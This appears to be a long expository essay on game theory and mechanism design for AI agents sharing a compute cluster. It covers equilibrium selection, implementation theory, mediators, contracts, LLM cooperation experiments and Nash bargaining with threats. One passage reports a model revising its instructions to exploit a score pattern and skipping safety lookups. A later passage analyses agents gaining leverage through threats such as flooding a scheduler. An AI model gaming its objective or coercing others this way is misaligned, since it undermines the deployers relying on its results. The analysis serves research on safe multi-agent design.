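| Fee | Confidence needed | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 100% | 100% | 55.6% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 100% | 96.7% | 27.8% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 98.9% | 90.0% | 26.7% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 98.9% | 86.7% | 5.6% |
| 0.20 | impossible | 77.8% | 53.3% | 1.1% |
| 0.30 | impossible | 70.0% | 45.6% | 1.1% |
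| 0.40 | impossible | 4.4% | 13.3% | 0% |

Above a fee of 0.15, mutual lookup is no longer an equilibrium, but both agents still do better with it than without it until the fee reaches 0.30. Sol mostly kept cooperating in that range, which suggests it followed the pair's joint payoff more than its own. Fable 5 behaved more as risk dominance would predict, giving up on lookup as the required confidence in its partner rose. However, lookup rates alone can't show what a model believed about its partner.

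The results for larger teams are more troubling for a deployer. With the fee at 0.10, universal lookup is an equilibrium for any number of agents, and they all prefer it to the alternative. But the bonus now depends on everyone. To be 90% sure that all its partners will look up, an agent must be about 95% sure of each partner in a team of three and almost 99% sure in a team of ten. Opus 4.8 looked up 74.1% of the time in teams of three, 38.2% in teams of five and 14.7% in teams of ten, and no team of six or more succeeded. It followed the answer format throughout, so formatting errors don't explain the decline. Sol still looked up 96% of the time in teams of ten, and 68.9% of those teams succeeded, about the rate expected from ten independent agents that are each right 96% of the time. Someone who checked only whether universal lookup was an equilibrium would have expected Opus to look up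 as often in teams of ten as in pairs.

A larger bonus lowers the required confidence. For a pair, it falls from 90% to 56% when the bonus rises from 0.50 to 0.80. With that increase, Fable 5's lookup rate rose from 20% to 67.8%, but its teams still never succeeded because few of the findings reached the agent that needed them.

Malenfant also had models revise their own instructions to improve their scores. With Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100% while lookups fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The model had learned that the unsafe option always had the highest advertised value. When Malenfant removed that pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, to zero. A default triggered only by bad results would not have taken effect for these teams until the pattern changed. To fix this, Malenfant optimised the instructions on groups of cases that looked identical but hid different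 dangers, and gave credit for lookups that improved the result. Muse then always did the lookup, and its teams succeeded under all three patterns.

Predicting which equilibrium a group of agents will reach is hard even in a small game. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, call it "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem". Instead of predicting, a cautious deployer could judge a rule by its worst equilibrium or look for a rule with no bad equilibria.

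### Requiring every equilibrium to be good

Implementation theory studies how to find such rules. A planner wants different outcomes in different circumstances, which the agents can observe but the planner can't. On the cluster, for example, an equal split is wasteful on nights when firm 2 has little to run, and the agents may know which nights those are when the owner doesn't. *Partial implementation* means that at least one equilibrium produces the outcome the planner wants. *Full implementation* means that, whatever the circumstances, the equilibria produce all the outcomes the planner wants and no others.

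In an example from Maskin and Sjostrom, three agents report the circumstances to a planner, who ignores any lone dissenter. Because no agent can change the result alone, telling the truth and all telling the same lie are both equilibria.

Maskin identified the main limit on full implementation, a condition called *monotonicity*. Suppose an outcome is right in some circumstances. If the circumstances change but no agent starts to prefer another outcome to it, monotonicity requires that it still be right. When this condition fails, full implementation is impossible. The agents' old actions remain an equilibrium, because no agent has gained a reason to switch, so the planner still gets the old outcome even though it is no longer right.

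For example, suppose the owner wants to give the whole cluster to the firm that needs it more, and can't use payments or lotteries. Firm 2 needs it more on Monday, but on Tuesday firm 1 has an urgent deadline and needs it more. Each firm still prefers the whole cluster to half of it and half to nothing, so neither ranking has changed. Any equilibrium that gives firm 2 the cluster on Monday is therefore still an equilibrium on Tuesday, when the owner wants firm 1 to have it. This means the owner can't fully implement a goal that depends on how strongly the firms want something rather than only on how they rank the options.

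With three or more agents, monotonicity is also sufficient if an outcome counts as right whenever all agents, or all but one, like it best. In Maskin's mechanism, each agent reports the circumstances and names an outcome. If all agree on an outcome that is right in the reported circumstances, they get it. A lone dissenter can obtain a different outcome, but only one that it would not prefer if the others' report were true. So no agent can gain by contradicting a true report, and monotonicity ensures that some agent can gain by exposing a false one that leads to the wrong outcome. On the cluster, an agent cannot gain in this way by cooperating alone.

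Two agents are harder because when their reports conflict, the planner can't tell which is lying. The planner needs an outcome for conflicting reports that neither agent would lie to obtain. Moore and Repullo, in *Nash Implementation*, established exactly when two-agent implementation is possible, as did Dutta and Sen a year later. They were particularly interested in this case because it covers most contracts and bargaining. The simplest solution is a bad outcome that both agents always like less than anything the planner might want. The idle night is such an outcome if both firms dislike it enough. Similarly, Maskin and Sjostrom describe a two-agent mechanism for exchanging goods in which an agent usually ends up with nothing if the reports conflict.

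A planner who knows nothing about how the two agents rank the options can't count on having such an outcome. If the agents might rank the options in any order, a rule that never picks one option when both prefer another can be fully implemented only if it makes one of them a dictator.

The planner also has to be able to impose the bad outcome. A firm might respond to a cancelled booking by taking its jobs to another provider. Jackson and Palfrey (2001), in *Voluntary Implementation*, studied agents that can't be forced to accept a result. In one version of their model, every rejected outcome gives way to one that all agents find acceptable. In another, a veto restarts the whole procedure. They examined a rule that reproduces the allocations of a competitive market, and found that it could not be implemented in the version with acceptable replacements. It could be implemented in the version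 with restarts, provided the agents discount the future at all. Delay then takes the place of the idle night as the penalty, which would have no effect on a software agent that doesn't mind waiting. (Agents might also renegotiate a wasteful outcome among themselves.)

### Contrived games

Economists have long objected to another part of these mechanisms, the rule for cases in which more than one agent dissents. In Maskin's mechanism, each agent adds a number to its report, and a calculation on the sum selects one agent, who gets whatever it asked for. Whatever numbers the others choose, an agent can pick one that makes it the winner, so such a disagreement can be an equilibrium only if almost everyone already has their favourite outcome. In related "integer games", the agent with the highest number wins, so any losing agent could have won by naming a higher one. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux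 call devices of this kind "unappealing for well-known reasons". These devices remove bad equilibria by giving the agents a contest that has no sensible solution, so they provide little guidance about what real agents would do.

Maskin and Sjostrom reply that the general mechanisms are meant to show what is possible, not to be realistic, and that anyone applying the theory would look for something simpler. To exclude the endless contests, Jackson proposed requiring that every dominated action be dominated by some action that is not itself dominated.

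With Palfrey and Srivastava, he then designed a two-agent mechanism that passes this test. Each agent reports both agents' preferences, and gets nothing if what it says about its partner differs from what the partner says about itself. An agent may instead propose a pair of outcomes, in which case it gets nothing and its partner receives whichever of the two is better according to the partner's own report. It is therefore safest for each agent to report its own preferences honestly, and its best response to its partner's honest report is to match it. Maskin and Sjöström find it disturbing that an agent's only reason to be honest about itself is a move that no sensible partner would make. A mechanism by Sjöström avoids this problem.

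A deployer might still hesitate to use these mechanisms for agents that learn by trial and error, because the mechanisms also rely on agents avoiding weakly dominated actions.

In *Motives and Implementation* (1998), Glazer and Rubinstein considered experts who each have some evidence about a public decision. They showed that if the experts care only about making the right decision, every mechanism also has a bad equilibrium. Giving agents the same goal therefore doesn't guarantee that they will avoid bad equilibria.

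### Promises that are never paid

In Monderer and Tennenholtz's more practical approach, an outsider who can't change a game's rules offers the players payments on top of the game's payoffs. In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider, and sharing a provider halves its speed.

| | Agent 2 uses the fast one | Agent 2 uses the slow one |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 uses the fast one** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
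| **Agent 1 uses the slow one** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The outsider wants the agents to use different providers. Both ways of splitting up are equilibria, but the agents might fail to coordinate on one. The outsider therefore promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both use the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both use the slow one. Agent 1 now does best with the fast provider whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 does best with the slow one whatever agent 1 does. They end up on different providers, so the outsider pays nothing.

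The promises cover only situations that the outsider wants to avoid. Their purpose is to protect an agent that makes the desired choice when its partner does not. In general, the lowest cost of getting agents to choose a joint action *a*\* in this way is what they could gain in total by deviating from it one at a time:

*k*(*a*\*) = Σᵢ max over *b* of [*uᵢ*(*b*, *a*\*₋ᵢ) − *uᵢ*(*a*\*)].

This cost is zero exactly when *a*\* is already an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma without a default, each agent gains 1 by defecting on a cooperator, so the owner must pay 2 every night to bring about mutual cooperation. Once a reliable default has made cooperation an equilibrium, the owner can bring it about at no cost. The owner can promise an agent 1 if it asks for half while its partner asks for everything, which makes cooperating better for the agent than defecting, whatever its partner does.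 If the owner also approves mutual defection, the promise has to be larger than 1. Instead of promising money, the owner could run the cooperator's jobs on its half of the cluster, which would otherwise stand idle.

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, apply the idea to two firms that must each pick a format for their negotiating agents, either free-form language or structured messages. If both pick language, firm 1 gets 5 and firm 2 gets 3. If both pick structured messages, the payoffs are reversed. If the formats differ, each firm loses 2. The game has two equilibria in which the formats match and a third in which both firms choose at random. In the third, the formats differ about half the time, and the firms' combined payoff averages only 11/6, compared with 8 when the formats match.

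A mediator now promises a bonus worth 8 to any firm that picks language while the other picks structured messages:

| | Firm 2 picks language | Firm 2 picks structured |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 picks language** | 5, 3 | 6, −2 |
| **Firm 1 picks structured** | −2, 6 | 3, 5 |

Language is now the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, and the mediator never pays the bonus. The bonus must exceed 7, because otherwise firm 2 would have no strict reason to pick language when firm 1 picks structured messages. The scheme favours firm 1, which gets 5 instead of 3. A mediator that wanted to treat the firms equally could toss a coin to choose the format and tell both firms to use it. Each would average 4, and neither would gain by ignoring the instruction.

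Such promises work only if the agents believe them and the outsider can see what each agent did. Madmon and Tennenholtz consider them practical on platforms that already charge for tokens or computing time, but not in open-source or decentralised systems where nobody can make the payments.

Large promised payments can also encourage agents to make secret deals. In the example with two providers, agent 1 gets 13 if both agents use the fast one, compared with the 6 it normally gets. It could offer agent 2 2 units to switch, more than the 1 that agent 2 would lose, and the outsider would then have to pay the 10. Promising 2 to agent 1 and 5 to agent 2 would be enough to produce the desired choices, and the agents would have nothing to gain from such a deal.

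### A default in steps

An owner that can't tell which agent defected can't reward the lone cooperator, but it may be able to tell how many defected. The two requests add up to one and a half clusters if one agent asked for too much, and two clusters if both did. The owner could then give each firm a quarter of the machines, worth 1 to each, after one oversized request, and cancel the night after two.

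| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating is now better by 1 whatever the partner does, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Cooperating can remain better even when detection is imperfect. If the owner catches a fraction *q* of all unapproved combinations, defecting against a cooperator yields 3 − 2*q* on average and cooperating yields 2. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 − *q* and cooperating yields *q*. Cooperating is therefore better in both cases if *q* is more than half. A flat default worth 0 needs a detection rate of only a third to make cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium even if detection is perfect.

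Each step has to be large enough to matter by itself, so the total penalty must grow with the number of agents. Malenfant's bonus of 0.50 would be too small to divide into two steps. Looking up the danger always lowers an agent's payoff by 0.45, so each step would have to be worth more than that, and the whole bonus more than 0.90.

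## Mediators that punish and mediators that protect

To impose a default, even one in steps, the cluster's owner must see the agents' combined requests and be able to cancel them. A *mediator* can change the agents' incentives with less power. It is a third party, usually a program, that acts only for the agents that delegate to it and follows a rule announced in advance.

Suppose the owner accepts every booking, as in the original prisoner's dilemma, and an independent booking service offers to help. The service first announces what it will request if both agents delegate to it and what it will request if only one does. Each agent then either delegates or sends its own request, without knowing the other's choice. The service makes the bookings for the agents that delegated and has no control over an agent that didn't.

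The service's rule is to request half the cluster for each agent if both delegate, and the whole cluster for a lone agent that delegates. Each agent now has three options:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects | Agent 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent 1 delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating weakly dominates defecting. Both choices give the same payoff if the partner acts alone, but delegating gives 2 instead of 1 if the partner also delegates.

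What the service does for one agent when the other stays out is a default. Unlike the cancelled night, it leaves the agent outside free to choose its own action, so its value to that agent depends on how well the agent can respond. Write *c*₋ᵢ for the actions that the mediator takes for the others when agent *i* stays out. Delegation by everyone is an equilibrium if, for every agent *i* and every action *b*,

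*uᵢ*(*a*\*) ≥ *uᵢ*(*b*, *c*₋ᵢ),

where *a*\* is what the mediator does when everyone delegates. On the cluster, the best an outsider can do against a request for everything is to request everything too, which pays 1 instead of 2.

The service doesn't need to detect defection because it has a record of who delegated, and agents that have delegated no longer control their bookings, so they can't defect. This would fail if an agent could delegate under one name and send a second request under another. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since an agent with a defecting partner gets 1 whether it defects or delegates. But an agent loses nothing by delegating instead of defecting, even if its partner never delegates.

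Advice alone from the service would fail, just as a plain instruction to cooperate does. Tewolde and colleagues note that promises also fail if they don't bind the agents.

### Mediated equilibrium

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) summarises the general theory, which Monderer and Tennenholtz developed in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009). A mediator has a plan for every group of agents that might delegate to it, and the plan assigns each member an action, possibly at random. In a *mediated equilibrium*, the plans make it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The theory also allows agents to send the mediator more detailed messages, but Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that whatever a mediated equilibrium can achieve, a mediator can also achieve if agents only tell it whether they delegate.

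They also showed that in a symmetric game, one in which all agents are in the same position, some mediated equilibrium reaches the highest possible total payoff. To see why, let *v* be the highest average payoff that an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do. By the minimax theorem, a mediator that coordinates the other agents can hold a lone outsider to *v*. If all *n* agents used the strategy that guarantees *v*, each would get at least *v*, so the highest possible total must be at least *nv*. A mediator that reaches the highest total and assigns the roles at random therefore gives each agent at least *v* on average, and none gains by staying out.

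The argument gives no such guarantee when some agents are in a better position than others. It also applies only when agents leave one at a time. Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in *strong* mediated equilibria, in which no group can gain by leaving together. A deployer would want this stronger property if one firm ran several of the agents.

### The cost of punishing

The mediator in that argument holds an outsider to the lowest payoff it can. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021) call this a *punishing mediator* in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*. If every agent delegates, this mediator maximises the total payoff. Otherwise, it uses the agents that delegated to hurt those that didn't.

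In equilibrium, every agent delegates to the mediator, so the punishment is never carried out. McAleer and colleagues object that out of equilibrium, the agents that delegated have to carry it out, often harming themselves. They imagine a platform for restaurant reservations. If one diner insists on choosing a restaurant, the platform sends all the others there so that the diner probably won't get a table, which leaves most of the others without one too.

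On the cluster, when only one agent delegates, the service's fallback happens to be that agent's own best choice. But suppose the service could also flood the scheduler with junk requests, which would leave each firm with −1. A punishing mediator would do this when only one agent delegates, because the other agent's firm would then get −1 instead of 1. If an agent's partner delegates with probability *p* and otherwise defects, delegating now yields 2*p* − (1 − *p*) on average and defecting yields −*p* + (1 − *p*). Delegating is better only if *p* is more than 40%. With the milder fallback, delegating is better if there is any chance that the partner will delegate.

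McAleer and colleagues proposed a *Pareto mediator* instead, named after the economists' term for a change that benefits some people and harms nobody. Each agent submits an action and chooses whether to delegate to the mediator. The mediator calculates what the delegating agents would get if all the submitted actions took effect. It then looks for new actions that give these agents the highest total payoff without leaving any of them worse off.

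If both agents request the whole cluster and delegate, the mediator requests half for each instead, because their original requests would give them only 1 each. The mediator changes nothing if only one agent delegates, or if both delegate but one requests half and the other requests everything. In the second case, sharing the cluster would raise their total payoff from 3 to 4 but lower the payoff of the agent that requested everything from 3 to 2. An agent should therefore submit the greedy request, which protects it if its partner doesn't delegate, and leave the improvement to the mediator. In games with several possible improvements, the submitted actions also affect how the agents divide the gain, so choosing an action is part of the bargaining.

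In any two-agent game, delegating an action to a Pareto mediator is never worse than taking the same action alone. An equilibrium in which both agents delegate and neither randomises has at least as high a total payoff as any equilibrium of the original game in which neither randomises.

In 2021, McAleer and colleagues tested both mediators on simple programs that learned by trial and error. In random games with two agents and two actions each, the punishing mediator could do as well as the Pareto mediator, but it fell behind when there were more agents or actions. In a grid world called Cleanup, two agents ate apples that stopped growing if nobody cleaned a river. The agents learned to delegate every time to the Pareto mediator, but they never learned to delegate to the punishing one. When one agent tried it, its partner usually had not delegated, and the punishment hurt both. Trial-and-error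 learners had the same difficulty with the cancelled night, except that a lone attempt now does harm.

McAleer and colleagues used the restaurant experiment to test what happens when the mediator misjudges the agents' payoffs. They estimated diners' tastes from Yelp reviews and compared the mediators with a central planner that assigned everyone a table. The Pareto mediator did almost as well as the planner when the estimates were right. It did much better than the planner when tastes hidden from both mattered more, because the planner sent diners to restaurants they disliked. An agent that expects a bad result from a voluntary mediator can stay out, which limits the damage from the mediator's mistakes.

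### Freeloaders

Protecting the agents that delegate creates another problem when there are more than two agents, because an agent that doesn't delegate may benefit from the others' cooperation. Ivanov and colleagues studied a game in which each of three agents has one unit that it can keep or put into a fund. The fund doubles and is split equally among all three, so each unit contributed returns only two thirds of a unit to the agent that contributed it. If all three contribute, each gains 1, and if none does, each gains 0.

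Suppose one agent stays out and keeps its unit. The mediators respond as follows:

| Mediator's rule for the two agents that delegated | Gain of each | Outsider's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing: neither contributes | 0 | 0 |
| Pareto: both contribute | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Both contribute with 75% probability | 1/4 | 1 |

An agent that stays outside the Pareto mediator does better than it would by joining, since it would get only 1 as the third member. McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that staying out can be better in games with more than two agents. The punishing rule removes the advantage of staying out but leaves the other two agents with nothing.

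The last rule is the compromise Ivanov and colleagues derived. If the two agents contribute less than 75% of the time, they give up more than they need to. Above 75%, the third agent prefers to stay out. At exactly 75%, the third agent is indifferent, so a cautious designer would choose a slightly lower rate.

In their 2023 experiments, the mediator had to learn such a rule through reinforcement learning, and the agents learned whether to delegate in the same way. A *naive* mediator maximised the total payoff of the agents that had delegated. A *constrained* mediator had to meet two further conditions on average: an agent that delegates must get at least what it would get without delegating, and an agent that doesn't delegate must get no more than it would get by delegating. During training, the program put more weight on a condition whenever the mediator violated it. The table shows the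 agents' average reward as a share of what they would get if everyone contributed.

| Number of agents | No mediator | Naive mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2% | 65.2% | 89.1% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 82.7% |
| 25 | 0% | 1.4% | 81.7% |

With three agents, two ended up delegating to the naive mediator while the third free-rode. The constrained mediator learned to contribute 77% of the time when two agents had delegated, close to the theoretical 75%, and agents delegated to it 92% of the time.

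The condition on the agents that delegate matters too. In a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, agent 2 can also sacrifice itself, which gives agent 1 a payoff of 5 and agent 2 nothing. The naive mediator chose the sacrifice because its total of 5 beats the 4 from mutual cooperation. Agent 2 never delegated, because it could get 1 by defecting. The mediator does best by choosing the sacrifice half the time and mutual cooperation the other half, so that agent 2 averages 1 and the total averages 4.5. The constrained mediator learned to choose cooperation 60% of the time and the sacrifice 40%, and both agents almost always delegated.

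The constrained mediator was less successful in a ten-round version of the fund with three agents. When agents could join or leave every round, it reached 48% of the best reward and the naive mediator reached 15%. When agents had to delegate for the whole game or not at all, both mediators reached more than 96%. A longer commitment only has to benefit an agent overall, so the mediator can make the agent take a loss in one round and make up for it in another. A deployer could let agents delegate for a week of bookings instead of a night.

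### Language models with mediators and contracts

These early mediators served programs trained for one game. The CoopEval experiments of Tewolde and colleagues were the first to offer mediation to language models, and compared it with other ways of sustaining cooperation. They used four social dilemmas:

- the prisoner's dilemma
- a public goods game similar to the fund above, in which three agents' contributions grow by half instead of doubling
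- a trust game, in which one agent decides whether to invest more money with a partner while the partner decides whether to share the returns
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. All are older than the main models in Malenfant's experiments. Each was told to maximise its own points. Without help, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in every game except the public goods game, and the other models rarely cooperated.

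Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms. With *repetition*, the same agents played again and again and remembered the last three rounds. With *reputation*, they met new partners each round and saw what those partners had done before. *Mediation* let them delegate to a mediator, and *contracts* let them agree to pay each other depending on what they did.

In theory, all four can work. Suppose a game has an equilibrium *s*\* that is worse for every agent than some joint action *a*. Tewolde and colleagues show in their Theorem 1 that the agents can then get the payoffs of *a* in an equilibrium of the modified game. Repetition and reputation both require further rounds to be likely enough, and reputation also requires records that cover the partners' earlier partners. The equilibrium is *subgame perfect*, meaning no agent would gain by abandoning its strategy at any later point,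 even after an agent had broken the plan.

For mediation, the proof uses a simple default. If everyone delegates, the mediator plays *a*. Otherwise it plays *s*\* for the agents that delegated. A lone outsider then faces partners who all play their part of *s*\*. Because *s*\* is an equilibrium, the outsider can do no better than play its own part, which gives it less than *a* would. This fallback is far milder than the harshest punishment, because the delegating agents do only what they might have done anyway. The booking service's rule is an example. The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria, however, and universal defection remains one under every mechanism.

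The theorem also doesn't determine who writes the mediator's rule. In the experiments, each agent proposed a mediator and then voted to approve any number of the proposals. The proposal with the most approvals took effect, with ties broken at random, and each agent then decided whether to delegate to that mediator. The agents chose contracts the same way, but the winning contract took effect only if every agent then accepted it.

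The table shows the average score over all games and pairings of models, where 0% is what agents get if everyone defects and 100% is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation of a population in which models that earn more gradually replace those that earn less. The simulation didn't work for reputation.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
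| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, with partners' own record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Contracts have an advantage over mediation that the theorem doesn't show. A contract can require each agent to pay a large sum to every other agent that cooperates. Cooperating is then the best choice whatever the others do, so an agent doesn't need to predict its partners. This works much like the promised payments of *k*-implementation, except that the agents pay each other, so no outsider has to provide the money. Mediation still requires all the agents to delegate, which may explain why it scored 83% in the prisoner's dilemma but only 47% in the public goods game with three agents.

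Weaker models account for much of the remaining gap. Under mediation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini averaged about 86%, GPT-5.2 76%, Qwen 58% and GPT-4o 24%. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Poor proposals were a smaller problem. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, at least 80% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, but a group needs only one good proposal that its members recognise.

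Reputation did surprisingly badly. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record, and more information about the partner's past lowered cooperation further.

The selection results are the most encouraging for a deployer who worries that competition will produce more selfish agents. With repetition, mediation or contracts, models that failed to cooperate earned less, their share of the population shrank, and cooperation became almost universal. Without any of these mechanisms, selection removed what little cooperation there was. After selection, repetition did about as well as mediation and contracts, without needing a third party. A mediator seems to help most when capable agents have to deal with less capable ones. But selection only changed the mix of six existing models, so it didn't test a model trained specifically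 to exploit a mediator, which would be a harder case.

### Binding offers

Mediation and contracts can also work together. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, first considered agents that pay one another for keeping to a plan, without a third party. An agent could then both withdraw its promised payments and depart from the plan, which makes the best plan unstable in some games. They therefore added a mediator that makes each agent a *binding offer*. The offer specifies what the agent must do and a payment *τᵢ*, which is negative if the agent receives money. The agent must accept or decline the whole offer.

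The payments must add up to zero, so the mediator neither provides nor keeps any money. Each agent must also get at least its *exit value*:

*uᵢ*(*a*) − *τᵢ* ≥ *vᵢ*, where *vᵢ* = min over the others' strategies of max over *i*'s own strategies of *uᵢ*.

The exit value is the payoff an agent gets if it declines, the others do whatever hurts it most, and it responds as well as it can. Liu and colleagues call an arrangement that meets these conditions a *mediated self-enforcing transfer equilibrium*. They prove that one exists for any plan whose total payoff is at least that of the game's worst Nash equilibrium. This is because every agent gets at least its exit value in a Nash equilibrium, so a plan with at least the same total produces enough to pay every agent its exit value.

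Payments solve the problem of the sacrificing agent. Each agent's exit value in that game is 1, so the mediator can have agent 2 sacrifice itself if agent 1 pays it between 1 and 4. The total is then 5, compared with 4.5 for the best mediator without payments. The theory does not specify which payment in that range the mediator should choose.

The exit value is also the scheme's weak point. Liu and colleagues call it a pessimistic estimate and accept that one may view the behaviour behind it as a "non-credible threat", since the others might not want to hurt an agent that declines if this also hurt them. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma the threat is credible, because a selfish partner would defect anyway. Suppose instead that each agent on the cluster could flood the scheduler with junk requests, leaving both firms with −1. The exit value would fall from 1 to −1, and an offer worth 0 would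 satisfy the condition. But an agent that expected its partner only to defect would decline the offer and get 1. Software that carried out the threat automatically would make it credible, but would also bring back the drawback that McAleer and colleagues objected to. A designer can avoid the problem by calculating the exit value from what the others would plausibly do, as Theorem 1 does with *s*\*.

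### Letting the agents vote on the fallback

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) studied mediation in a simulated market rather than in small games. Eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and gained only from consuming the other two. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods without giving anything in return.

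At the start, the agents proposed and voted on rules for a mediator. Each rule determined what would happen to a trade if both sides delegated it and if only one did. The options were to carry out the trade as proposed, split the difference between unequal quantities, or cancel it. Cancelling is a protective default because the agent that delegated keeps its goods.

The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight conditions. From round 51 onwards, Ng and Shen added programs that cheated in every trade, until these made up 16 of the 34 participants. The honest agents' average payoffs, added up over all rounds, were as follows:

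| Condition | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 |
| Choosing one's own trading partners | 1,352 |
| Automatic fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 685 |

With mediation, the honest agents' payoffs rose even as the number of cheating agents grew. A stronger attack, in which language models tried to turn honest agents against each other, lowered the total by 13.3%.

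Contracts, which had ranked first in the small games, did worse in the market than communication alone, with 2,717 completed trades compared with 12,563. Each contract took several steps, and agents rejected many or let them expire. They also broke 21% of the contracts that came due. Breaking a contract carried only a fixed penalty, whereas agents could not cheat when both had delegated to the mediator. Mediation also took only one extra action per trade. A deployer should therefore consider how much effort a mechanism takes as well as whether it has a good equilibrium.

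Ng and Shen ran each condition only once and with a single model, so the smaller differences in the table could be chance. They also don't report which fallback the agents voted for. The instructions probably influenced the vote, because their sample design cancelled any trade that only one side had delegated. Mediation may have succeeded mainly because it guaranteed trades that both sides delegated. To measure the fallback's effect, an experimenter would have to set the fallback in advance and compare markets that differed only in their fallback.

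## The default as a bargaining position

So far, the cluster's owner has mostly approved a single division of the machines. Suppose the owner now approves any two requests that fit on the cluster together. The agents have to settle on a division, and each would like the larger share. If they reach no agreement, they receive the payoffs of the default, which bargaining theorists call the *disagreement point*. The default still deters the agents from asking for too much, but it can also affect how they divide the machines on nights when they do agree.

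### Dividing ten units

Suppose the whole cluster is worth 10 units. In the *Nash demand game*, each of two agents names the amount it wants without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get the default. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a version in which language models divide 100 tokens and the default is zero.

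If the default is worth 0 to both agents, every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10 is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that asks for more loses its share and one that asks for less gets less. An even split and a 9–1 split are both equilibria. Both agents demanding all 10 is also an equilibrium, because neither can gain by lowering its demand alone.

Now suppose the default is worth 4 to agent 1 and still 0 to agent 2. Agent 1 prefers the default to any share below 4, so the remaining equilibria are the splits from 4–6 to 10–0.

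Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, narrowed this down by asking what agreement two fully rational bargainers of equal skill would expect if each knew the other's preferences. He required that no available agreement be better for both. If the bargainers would choose an agreement from a large set, they should also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it. And if their positions are symmetric, they should gain equally. Only one agreement meets these conditions, and it is the one that maximises the product of the two gains over the disagreement point:

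(*x*₁ − *d*₁)(*x*₂ − *d*₂),

where *x* is what an agent gets from the agreement and *d* is what the default is worth to it. When the agents divide a fixed number of units that both value at the same rate, the product is largest if they gain equally. With a default of (0, 0), they have 10 units of gain to share, so they split the cluster 5–5. With (4, 0), they have only 6 units of gain to share. Each gains 3, and the split is 7–3. In general, agent 1 gets

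*x*₁ = (10 + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2.

The split depends only on the difference between the two agents' default payoffs. If each agent loses 7 under the default, they reach the same 5–5 split as if each got 0.

A default can therefore favour one side without the deployer intending it. Suppose the owner responds to incompatible demands by giving each firm a quarter of the machines. If firm 1 has small urgent jobs that fit on a quarter and firm 2 has one large job that doesn't, these equal shares might be worth 4 units to firm 1 and nothing to firm 2. Firm 1 can then expect 7 units even if the throttle never takes effect.

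### Threats

Sometimes the bargainers can choose what happens if they disagree. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to these cases. Each side first commits to a threat to carry out if they fail to agree, and the two threats determine the disagreement point. Agent 1's share rises with *d*₁ − *d*₂, so its best threat is the one that increases this difference most, even if carrying it out would also hurt agent 1.

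Suppose agent 1 can threaten to flood the scheduler with junk requests, which would cost its own firm 1 and the other firm 3. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −3), and the split moves from 5–5 to 6–4. If agent 2 believes the threat, agent 1 gains a unit without having to carry it out. (A punishing mediator makes a similar threat on behalf of the agents that delegate to it.)

If the owner imposes the default itself and can also block the junk requests, it can take this choice away from the agents. But the firms can still change what the default is worth to them. If firm 1 reserves spare machines elsewhere that make an idle night worth 4 to it, its share rises from 5 to 7, so it would pay up to 2 a night for machines it never expects to use.

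### Milder defaults and tougher demands

Nash's bargaining solution assumes that the agents reach an agreement. If they might not, the severity of the default matters again, even when it is the same for both. Suppose each agent demands either a modest 4 or a tough 6, and the default is worth *d* to each.

| | Agent 2 demands 4 | Agent 2 demands 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 demands 4** | 4, 4 | 4, 6 |
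| **Agent 1 demands 6** | 6, 4 | *d*, *d* |

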